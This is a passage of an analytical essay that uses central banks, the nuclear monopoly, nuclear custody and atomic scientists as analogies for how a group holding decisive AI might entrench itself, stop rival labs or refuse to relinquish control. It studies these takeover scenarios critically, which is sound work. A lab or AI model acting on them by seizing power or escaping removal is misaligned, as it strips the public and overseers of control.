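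The founders of the Federal Reserve had the same worries in 1913. Richardson's *Political Foundations of Central Bank Independence* lists limited powers, a regional structure and a limited lifespan among their safeguards. The regional Reserve Banks received twenty-year charters. In 1927, when the economy was doing well, Congress made them permanent unless it chose to dissolve them. Otherwise the charters would have come up for renewal in 1934, just after thousands of banks had failed in the Depression while the Fed did too little to stop the failures. Congress reorganised the Fed in 1935 anyway, though it did not have to.

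The Fed did not exceed its legal term, because the legislature that had set the end date also removed it. But the episode shows that relying on end dates is risky, because legislators can lawfully cancel one during a quiet period, several years before they learn how badly the institution can fail.

### How often legislatures take independence back

Removability is easier to measure. Romelli and Garriga have each scored the world's central bank laws from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence), using features such as how well the law protects the governor's job and how far it restricts lending to the government. Romelli's *New data and recent trends in central bank independence* (2024) covers more years, while Garriga's dataset covers more countries.

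| | Romelli | Garriga |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 155 | 192 |
| Years | 1923–2023 | 1970–2023 |
| Reforms that raised independence | 279 | 345 |
| Reforms that reduced it | 91 | 74 |
| Reductions as a share of all reforms | 25% | 17% |

In Garriga's data, a reduction in central bank independence happened in about 0.8% of country-years. If that rate were constant and unaffected by what happened in earlier years, a central bank would have roughly a 22% chance of at least one reduction in thirty years. Reductions have recently made up a larger share of reforms, accounting for 42 of the 174 since 2000.

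So lawmakers can take independence back and sometimes do, whereas the Bolsheviks' rivals could not take power back from them. But most reforms have increased independence. Greater independence usually makes central bankers harder to remove or overrule, so by this measure legislatures have deliberately reduced their own control for decades. Garriga finds one exception, which is that protections for governors' jobs have not increased overall since 2000. The countries with large reductions since then include Belarus, Turkmenistan and Venezuela. In such places a reduction probably gives the ruler more power, and voters may gain nothing.

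These scores also measure law and not practice. A governor with excellent legal protection may still do what the president wants.

Central banks mostly avoid self-succession. The US president nominates the Fed's seven governors, who serve terms of up to fourteen years, and the Senate must approve them. The twelve regional banks have a small element of self-succession. According to Brookings, private-sector directors appoint each bank's president with the governors' approval, and five of these presidents vote on interest rates at any one time. The governors therefore help choose some of the people they vote with. In December 2025, the governors renewed the regional presidents' terms through 2031.

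### What grew after 2008 and 2020

Central banks do worst at keeping their remit from growing. The Fed's total assets grew from about $0.9 trillion in mid-2008 to $4.5 trillion by the end of 2014, after the financial crisis, and nearly $9 trillion in 2022, after the pandemic. The Fed has since reversed some of this growth. FinRegRag's *Central Bank Independence*, a critical commentary, reports that between 2005 and 2025 the Fed's holdings of securities grew from roughly $800 billion to $6.4 trillion, and the reserves it owes to banks grew from $8.4 billion to $3 trillion. The federal debt grew nearly fivefold over those years, so the Fed would have bought more bonds in any case, but its holdings grew eightfold.

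The Fed also took on new kinds of activity, which suggest a wider remit more clearly than a larger balance sheet does. In 2008 it rescued AIG, an insurance company, and began buying mortgage-backed securities on a huge scale. In 2020 it offered loans to ordinary companies and to cities, which brought it close to deciding who deserves public money.

Tucker explains how one central bank function leads to another. A central bank that lends to banks in a panic needs to know which of them are sound, so it wants access to their books. It then wants a say in the rules that keep banks sound. Each step is reasonable, and a custodian could expand in the same way, from stopping dangerous AI projects to inspecting data centres, and then to supervising the companies and researchers who might use those centres.

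The usual defence of this growth is that elected politicians accepted it. Congress passed a law in 2010 that widened the Fed's supervision of large financial firms but also required the Treasury's approval for emergency lending. In 2020 it provided up to $454 billion, mostly to support the Fed's lending programmes. Legislatures elsewhere have assigned central banks new tasks themselves. Romelli notes, for example, that Hungary added environmental sustainability to its central bank's goals in 2023.

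The best evidence for this defence is that the Fed gave up several of its 2020 emergency programmes when politicians overruled it. In November 2020 the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, refused to extend them past the end of the year and asked for the unused money back. The Fed believed the emergency wasn't over and said publicly that it would prefer to keep the programmes, but it let them close within weeks. Congress soon barred it from reopening the same programmes without new legislation.

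Tucker is less satisfied with acceptance after the fact. He argues that legislators have strong incentives to delegate without setting clear goals, which leaves experts to set them. He thinks the European Central Bank should have consulted elected politicians before using its powers in ways nobody had contemplated. FinRegRag proposes fixed limits on the Fed's power to create reserves, with temporary exceptions that only Congress could extend. A custodian's charter could similarly make emergency powers expire unless someone other than the custodian voted to renew them.

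### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

The main threat to the Fed since 2025 has come from President Trump, who wanted lower interest rates. In August 2025 he tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, citing allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed, which she denies. By law, a president can dismiss a governor only "for cause", and lower courts kept her in office while she sued.

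In January 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed the Fed over what its chair, Jerome Powell, had told Congress about renovating its headquarters. Daily Tribune's *Political pressure on Fed seen as cautionary tale for BSP* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase head Jamie Dimon was among those who defended the Fed's independence. NewsTalk 1320 KWHN's *Federal Judge Blocks Subpoenas Of Fed Chair Jerome Powell* (2026) reports that a judge blocked the subpoenas in March.

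Powell's term as chair ended in May, and Kevin Warsh, Trump's nominee, replaced him. Powell still has a vote because his separate term as a governor runs until January 2028. Warsh said on July 1 that the Fed would remain independent and try to bring inflation down (ABC News, *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation*, 2026). That probably ruled out the rate cuts Trump was seeking. Later that month, Trump said he still wanted a cut but would defer to Warsh (Halaschak, *Trump says he will defer to Warsh on rate hike*, 2026).

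On June 29 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in Cook's case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority upheld the governors' protection from dismissal without cause and held that a president must give them notice and a hearing before dismissing them. The Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were sufficient cause. The same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it let presidents dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will.

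The majority justified the exception partly by citing the First and Second Banks, which early Congresses had kept free of political control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw a serious tension between the two rulings. No agency of the 1790s supervised anything like AI, so if Congress created an independent body to hold decisive AI, the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will.

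Trump tried again in October, when he set up a committee to question Cook, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members are Trump's top economic adviser and two of his other appointees, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Cook declined in November to appear, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. She was still a governor in early December. The hearing is now due on December 14, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026).

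Richardson credits the governors with withstanding these attacks by continuing to do their jobs, and thinks the Senate and the Supreme Court did little. This seems unfair to the courts, since without their orders Cook would have been out of office in 2025. A president may not need to dismiss anyone to appoint a majority of the board, since one of the seven seats normally becomes vacant every two years and a president who serves eight years can fill four.

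The more likely failure for a chartered custodian may therefore be that the government captures it, and the experts stay in office but do what a president wants. A president would gain far more from capturing an AI custodian than from capturing the Fed. Long terms, dismissal only for cause and court orders that keep officials in place during a lawsuit protect against capture, but they also make it harder to remove a custodian that has gone wrong.

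### Which custodians resemble a central bank?

A coalition of labs or states that received decisive AI under a law would have a lot in common with a central bank, but a lab that used its AI to stop its rivals and asked for approval afterwards would have very little.

| Feature | Central bank | Coalition chartered by law | Lab that acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of its power | Delegated by a legislature | Delegated by a legislature or treaty | Built the AI and used it without permission |
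| Task | Standing, with occasional emergencies | Begins as an emergency, probably becomes standing | An emergency that may have no natural end |
| End date or condition | Usually none now | Whatever the charter contains | A condition that it judges itself |
| Who can remove it | The legislature, by changing the law | The same, if members can enforce the decision | Perhaps nobody |
| Need for cooperation | Treasury, courts and commercial banks | Members' staff, chips and inspectors | Staff, chips and electricity, for now |
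| Organised enemies | Mostly political critics | States and companies left outside | Rival labs and their governments |
| Cohesion and ideology | Shared professional norms, with open dissent | Mixed | Often strong |
| Scope of its power | A narrow goal with wide economic effects | A narrow mandate, with an AI that can do much more | The same |

The charter is valuable because the legislature that grants it remains outside the group, knows what powers it granted, and can revoke them. A legislature can speak for itself, unlike the dependent peoples whom colonial powers governed in trust. A lab that acted first might still ask a legislature for approval, but the vote would mean little if the legislators knew they couldn't undo what the lab had done.

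Even the chartered coalition differs importantly from a central bank, because central bankers never have the means to overrule the legislature that appointed them. They have no soldiers, and they rely on courts and officials to enforce their decisions.

Central banks come closest to overriding elected governments when they use financial pressure. In November 2010 the European Central Bank warned Ireland's finance minister that it would keep authorising emergency loans to Irish banks only if the government asked for a bailout. The government, which was already discussing one, applied within days. The ECB's independence rests on a treaty that can be changed only if every member state agrees, and it was able to put heavy pressure on an elected government. But it could not have stopped Irish voters from replacing that government, as they did three months later.

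Biddle in 1836 and the Fed in 2020 both lost powers they wanted to keep, and neither could have kept them. Their record is good evidence that experts obey a legislature that can enforce its decisions, but much weaker evidence about experts who could refuse, as the holders of decisive AI could.

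## What have the holders of nuclear weapons done with their advantage?

Unlike a central bank, a state with nuclear weapons can refuse to give up its power, because nobody can disarm it by force without risking terrible destruction. Nearly every state that built nuclear weapons still has them. But the officials who guard the weapons answer to a government that can dismiss them, and American officials have given up custody several times because a president or Congress told them to.

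### Four years with the only bomb

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from July 16, 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb, to August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* No one has come closer to sole possession of a decisive technology, though the bomb was less decisive than it looked. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. The historian David Holloway describes war plans in which the Allies would bomb the Soviet Union, build up forces in Britain, and advance from North Africa to re-enter Europe, much as they had in World War II.

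The American government offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, which asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the consultants, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential of them. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations.

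The consultants wanted the Authority itself to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb, because they did not trust a system in which countries promised not to build bombs and inspectors checked on them. Inspectors would then not have to guess why a country had such a plant, because having one outside the Authority's control would itself be a warning. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have plants of their own and time to respond.

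The United States would give up its advantage in stages:

1. During the negotiations, it would reveal the theory that other governments needed to judge the plan. Acheson's committee thought this might save a well-equipped country up to one year out of the five it would need to build a bomb.
2. Once the Authority existed, it would survey and take control of uranium and thorium everywhere, which meant sending its staff into other countries' territory. The United States would share most of its remaining scientific knowledge.
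3. The Authority would take over the plants that produced bomb material, including the American ones, and build others abroad.
4. Last of all, it would take charge of research on explosives, and the Americans would explain how to build a bomb.

The United States would also eventually have to stop making bombs and give up those it had, but the consultants set no date. Acheson's committee stressed that the American government would make that decision itself. The consultants reassured American readers that if the plan failed partway through, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

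### Why the Soviet Union refused

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American plan at the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority but wanted swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to avoid punishment. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after a system of control was working and the punishments were in place. He explained that a country needs "more than words" before it gives up a winning weapon.

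Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin agreed that autumn to add international inspection, but the inspectors would work within the Security Council, where he had a veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals ten to none at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but everyone understood that the Soviet Union would veto the plan in the Security Council.

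Soviet leaders had good reasons to dislike the order of steps the Americans proposed. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: how far its research had progressed and how much uranium it had, neither of which the Americans knew. Baruch was asking it to show both cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. A map of Soviet atomic facilities would also have given the Americans a list of targets. Since America's allies dominated the United Nations, a Soviet adviser expected the Authority to be American in practice.

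A fairer order might not have helped. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe see a deeper obstacle in the fact that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack.

It is harder to say whether the Americans would have kept their side of the bargain. Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants sincerely believed in their plan, but that Baruch's team supported only a deal that required no substantial American compromise. A 2026 LessWrong post, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, dismisses the American offer as a "pinky promise". This is a little harsh, because the Authority would have gained knowledge and factories before the final stage, but the other countries could not have forced the United States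 to carry out that stage.

A safety-motivated group with decisive AI would probably prefer the same order. It would ask its rivals to stop work and admit inspectors, and it would keep its own AI until it was sure they had complied. The rivals would then have to trust the group when they were least able to resist it.

The Americans also had a reason to share that a custodian might lack. The consultants wrote that the American monopoly would end eventually whatever the country did, so by making an agreement it would give up a few years of advantage at most. A custodian that could stop every rival project would have no such reason to share, like a junta that is sure of keeping power.

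### Why the United States did not attack first

The United States could have tried to use force to stop a hostile state from getting the bomb. Several American generals favoured this, including Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz. In 1949 George Eliot, a military writer, proposed an ultimatum under which American bombers would destroy the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan.

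The British philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar argument. A listener at one of his speeches remembered him recommending a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, because a later war would be far worse. But according to the study *Russell and Preventive War*, Russell wanted other countries to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control, and critics ignored this condition. His reasoning resembles the case for a pivotal act because both rely on a short period in which one side can easily stop the other.

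Talk of preventive war became more open in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Time's *Background For War* recounts that the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested a "war of aggression for peace", and that the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for saying he would carry out an attack if ordered to. Truman stopped officials from talking this way.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly. The American public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home. The United States had few bombs, and planners did not know where to aim them. The Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in response. Many officials saw no hurry because they thought the Soviet Union was years away from a bomb, and some believed alliances and economic aid could contain it. Moral reluctance mattered too.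 The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war was widespread among planners, but leaders spoke of it cryptically because Americans were not supposed to strike first.

Most of these reasons concern what the United States could not do, or did not think urgent. A custodian would have the means to stop its rivals, perhaps without killing anyone, and would think the danger urgent. The restraint of the 1940s is therefore weak evidence about whether a custodian would hold back.

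### Who has given nuclear weapons up

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and only South Africa has given up its entire arsenal. It made six bombs in secret. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction soon after he took office in 1989, and the country had dismantled them by the time it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. He told the public about them in 1993. South Africa faced less of a threat because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. Some critics suspect that his government also wanted to keep the bombs from its successors, Nelson Mandela's African National Congress, which won power in 1994.

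Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and had sent all of them to Russia by the end of 1996. Ukraine had the most, with about 1,900 long-range warheads. Moscow kept the launch codes, so the three countries possessed the weapons but did not fully control them. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders in return for it giving up the weapons. Russia broke its promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. A group considering giving up its AI in return for guarantees would surely take this into account.

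Of the ten states that built nuclear weapons, one gave them up, or 10%. Including the three states that inherited weapons, all of which gave them up, raises the rate to four out of thirteen, or 31%. The 10% figure is the better one for a lab that builds its own AI, since the inheritors are more like a group that acquires somebody else's system and cannot fully operate it. Neither figure includes countries such as Sweden, which considered building a bomb and stopped before it had one, a step that seems to be much easier than giving up an existing weapon.

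### The promise in Article VI

Five of the states that kept their nuclear weapons have promised to negotiate about giving them up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1967. Other members agree not to acquire one. In exchange, Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and names no body to judge compliance. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion, but it could not force them to.

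The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty once gave members without nuclear weapons some leverage, because after 25 years the members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. As with the charters of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, the people who could have used the end date gave it up. In return, the members without nuclear weapons got new promises, including regular conferences to review progress. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

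The United States and Russia have given up nuclear weapons they no longer needed but kept enough to destroy each other. In the mid-1980s, there were about 70,000 warheads in the world. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states had 12,187 in January 2026. The total is still falling as the United States and Russia dismantle old warheads, but the number in military stockpiles, which are available for use, rose by about 130 in a year to 9,745.

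The agreements that limited them have also lapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main terms, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that complaint from a Kremlin spokesman in late September. Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the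 Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which falls well short of agreeing on a number of warheads.

### What nuclear states have gained from their weapons

Nuclear weapons do not seem to have made states better at coercing others. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force to make another change its behaviour. Perkovich (2017) summarises their main results in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their book. States with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for states without them. When only the threatening state had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16%. In a separate analysis of 348 territorial disputes, nuclear states won concessions about as often as others did (35% against 36%).

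Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a nuclear attack is a poor way to take territory or change a government, and would do the attacker great political harm. The target of a nuclear threat therefore often doubts that an attack will follow. Britain had nuclear weapons in 1982 but still had to send troops to fight before Argentina left the Falkland Islands.

The numbers have weaknesses, some of which Perkovich mentions. They include only ten successes by nuclear states, and three of those came from one event, in which the United States, Britain and France each told Serb forces to pull their heavy guns back from Sarajevo. A powerful state may also get what it wants without threatening anyone, so that only the hard cases end in threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, tried to adjust for this selection effect and still found no advantage for nuclear states.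 They accept that nuclear weapons may deter attacks. This fits the wider record, in which the weapons have helped governments keep what they had but have not enabled any of them to rule the world.

### Who guards the weapons inside a state

During the war the American army controlled the bomb. After Nagasaki was destroyed, Truman ordered the army not to drop another atomic bomb without his permission. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, argues that Truman had not understood that Hiroshima was a city or that a second bomb would follow so soon, and that he feared he had lost control. In 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The army had wanted to keep its laboratories, factories and bombs, but it obeyed and handed them to the commission at the start of 1947.

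Military leaders soon asked for the bombs back. In July 1948, while the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin, Truman refused and told them that "this isn't a military weapon". He partly gave way during the Korean War. In April 1951, he transferred nine bombs to the air force shortly before dismissing General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his conduct of the war. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, describes Wellerstein's view that the transfer and the dismissal were an unspoken bargain, in which the military got some weapons and accepted the loss of a popular commander.

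Under President Eisenhower the military gained custody of most of the stockpile, and by 1967 it had every finished weapon. The civilian commission did not resist, and in 1974 Congress abolished it, partly because it was both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. So both the army and the commission could be removed as guardians. But civilian custody, which Truman had meant as a safeguard, disappeared without any single decision to end it. The remaining safeguard was the rule that only the president could order the weapons' use.

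The political scientist Peter Feaver explains this history in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) as a conflict between two demands: the weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and they must never work otherwise. Measures that help with one demand tend to hurt the other. An enemy could disable the arsenal by killing a few leaders if officers need permission for everything, but an officer might start a war if he can act alone. Feaver calls the two approaches assertive and delegative control, and argues that the choice depends on how far civilians trust the military and how little time they expect to have. Eisenhower, for example, approved secret instructions in the late 1950s that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him.

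Engineers eased this conflict with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. In 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe and worried that an ally's pilots could take off with American bombs, with only one American guard to stop them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons there. The locks let the military keep bombs close to the front while the codes stayed further up the chain of command. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) says the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, since each side was safer if the other's weapons were secure.

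A custodian could use similar locks to stop a rogue employee from taking over its AI, but the locks would not protect against whoever controls the codes. The American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and the locks make that authority more effective. An AI lab that copied the system would need to divide the codes among people who did not all answer to its chief executive, preferably including some outsiders.

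### Dahl's case against guardians

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), the political theorist Robert Dahl argues that citizens of democratic countries had in effect left their most important decision, nuclear strategy, to a small group of leaders and experts. He calls this guardianship, after the philosophers who Plato thought should rule because they knew best what was good for everyone.

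Dahl denies that experts are qualified to rule as guardians, though he takes the case for them seriously because nuclear strategy is complicated and most voters know very little about it. To deserve power, guardians would need to know what is morally right and how to achieve it, and have the virtue to act on that knowledge. How many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill to protect its own is a moral question, and physicists and generals have no special training in it. Their technical knowledge is also less reliable than it looks, since nobody has ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Citizens can sensibly let experts handle some decisions, as patients do with doctors, but they should keep the final say.

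Voters could help decide years in advance what kinds of nuclear weapons to build and when their country might use them, even though they can't take part when a president has only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. Dahl wanted new communications technology to help citizens understand such questions, and suggested that randomly chosen groups of citizens could study an issue at length. A defender of guardianship can point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record is impressive, but it could owe something to luck and doesn't show that citizens would have done worse.

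Dahl's argument applies directly to a safety-focused lab. Its staff may know more than anyone else about how AI could go wrong, but that expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how much freedom or prosperity other people should give up to reduce the risk. Paul Tucker's rule that legislatures should not delegate big choices about values leads to the same conclusion.

### How closely does a custodian resemble them?

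| Feature | State with nuclear weapons | Officials who guard them | Custodian of decisive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of its power | Built the weapons, or inherited them | Delegated by a government | Built the AI, or received it from a state |
| Task | Standing deterrence | Standing custody | An emergency that may have no natural end |
| End date or condition | A promise to negotiate, with no date | Whenever the government decides | Probably a condition that it judges itself |
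| Who can remove it | Nobody outside; voters in some states can change the leaders | The president or the legislature | Boards and governments, while they can still enforce a decision |
| Need for cooperation | Its own officers, engineers and taxpayers | Codes and orders from above | Staff, chips and electricity, for now |
| Organised enemies | Rival states | Few of their own | Rival labs and states, if it uses force |
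| Cohesion and ideology | Varies; fear of rivals helps | Professional discipline | Often strong |
| Scope of its power | Destruction and threats of it | Safekeeping | A narrow mandate, with an AI that can do much more |

A lab that stopped its rivals would be more like a nuclear state than like the state's guardians, because nobody above it could order it to hand anything over. A national project would start out like the guardians, and might stay that way if the government kept control of the codes and had people who could operate the AI without the project's leaders.

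The record of nuclear states supports both the fear that a custodian will never let go and the hope that it will leave the rest of the world alone, depending on which measure of entrenchment we use. Nuclear states do badly on overstay, if more than fifty years is too long for negotiations "at an early date". They also do badly on removability, because no outsider can lawfully and practically take the weapons away. Self-succession varies. American and British voters have replaced the leaders who control the weapons many times, while North Korea's leadership has passed from father to son. Remit growth has been modest. Governments have used the bomb to justify a great deal of secrecy, but no state has turned it into general rule over others.

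The hopeful reading is weaker for AI. A nuclear state would still need soldiers, police and officials to govern a conquered country, whereas decisive AI might do much of their work. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that additional nuclear weapons add little once a state can strike back after any attack, and they see no such plateau for AI.

The end of an AI monopoly might also be harder to notice than the end of the nuclear one. American aircraft found radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days, and the Modern War Institute at West Point expects no equivalent signal from the first superintelligent AI. If a custodian couldn't tell whether a rival had caught up, it could keep believing that the emergency required it to stay in charge.

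## What became of scientists who tried to govern what they built?

The scientists who made the first atomic bombs never had a chance to keep them. Some of them tried to influence who would learn the physics, whether the United States would drop a bomb, and who would control atomic energy after the war. They had some success with secrecy and the postwar law, but almost none with the bombing. The government later revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the most famous of them. If a safety-focused lab resembles these scientists, we should expect somebody else to take the decisions away from it.

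### Physicists who kept a secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and secrecy was alien to science.

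The discovery of fission meant that a bomb might be possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. By March 1939 Szilard, Enrico Fermi and others at Columbia University had found that each released about two. Fermi had first answered Szilard's plea for secrecy with "Nuts!", but he accepted a majority decision and asked the journal to delay their papers. British physicists and a laboratory in Washington agreed to cooperate, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, which was enough to defeat the plan. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone else would stick to the agreement, and believed that the important facts had already leaked. His team published its neutron count in April, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

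Szilard was afraid that Germany would build a bomb first. In August 1939 he drafted a letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the danger and asked him to support American research. Szilard, who had tried hardest to slow the spread of nuclear physics, thus helped start the bomb project. In 1942 Germany decided against a similar effort, but the Americans did not know that.

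The American government at first left secrecy to the physicists. As late as April 1940, an admiral told them to censor themselves as they saw fit. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who withheld the sensitive ones. Fermi had already agreed to keep back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. German scientists overestimated carbon's absorption and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the measurement might have changed the course of the war.

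A few physicists governed a dangerous technology for about two years. They could do this because other scientists and editors agreed to help, and because the government did not yet want to control it.

### Who decided to use the bomb

The army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942. Leo Szilard hoped that his patent rights in the nuclear reactor would give him a say in how the project was run. Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* reports that General Leslie Groves, who led the project, told him to sign the rights over or leave. Szilard signed because he expected to have even less influence outside it. The government filed about 2,100 secret patent applications, partly to stop scientists and contractors from using ownership to influence policy.

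Groves also considered harsher methods. *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015) describes a draft order from October 1942 that would have interned Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. Groves never sent it, but he had agents follow Szilard and kept him on the project partly to watch him.

Germany surrendered in May 1945, which removed the reason many of the scientists had for building the bomb. On June 11, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, Szilard among them, sent the government *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control, and proposed showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. If international control seemed unlikely, they thought it might be better to delay even a demonstration, since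 other countries would join the race more slowly without knowing that the bomb worked. Army censors inked out parts of the report.

Four more senior physicists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, disagreed. Five days later, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and endorsed direct military use. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised, although they had just offered advice on them.

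OSTI, the US energy department's information office, records that the committee advising the secretary of war sided with the four on June 21. Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman, which seventy other scientists signed. Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). The decision stayed with Truman and his advisers throughout, and because the scientists disagreed, officials had expert support for either choice.

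### What the scientists won, and what Oppenheimer lost

The scientists did better in Congress. In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic energy. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found the bill acceptable. But many scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, thought it would keep research under military control, and they objected to its prison terms of up to ten years for breaking security rules.

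The opponents formed a federation with a small Washington office and one secretary. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade union federation among their allies. Truman withdrew his support for the bill and in August 1946 signed a different one, which put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge.

This was a victory, but Congress made the decision, and the scientists did not get control themselves. Only one of the first five commissioners was a physicist. The new law also kept the government's monopoly, although TIME's *The Atomic Age* had reported that some scientists considered nationalising atomic research a fatal error. The scientists had also campaigned against heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets, but last-minute changes added them, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

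Oppenheimer seemed to have kept his influence. He helped to write the first American plan for international control, and he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main committee of scientific advisers. In October 1949 that committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing his past links with communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing, it announced on June 29, 1954 that it had voted four to one to deny him access to restricted data, with the physicist Henry Smyth dissenting (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). In 2022 the energy secretary vacated the decision, calling the process flawed.

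Edward Teller, a physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb and testified against Oppenheimer, went on advising American governments for decades. Officials pushed some of the scientists who disagreed with them out of nuclear policy, but other scientists stayed. A government that took over an AI lab could likewise keep the staff who shared its aims.

### The biologists at Asilomar

Biologists had more success in the 1970s. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause.

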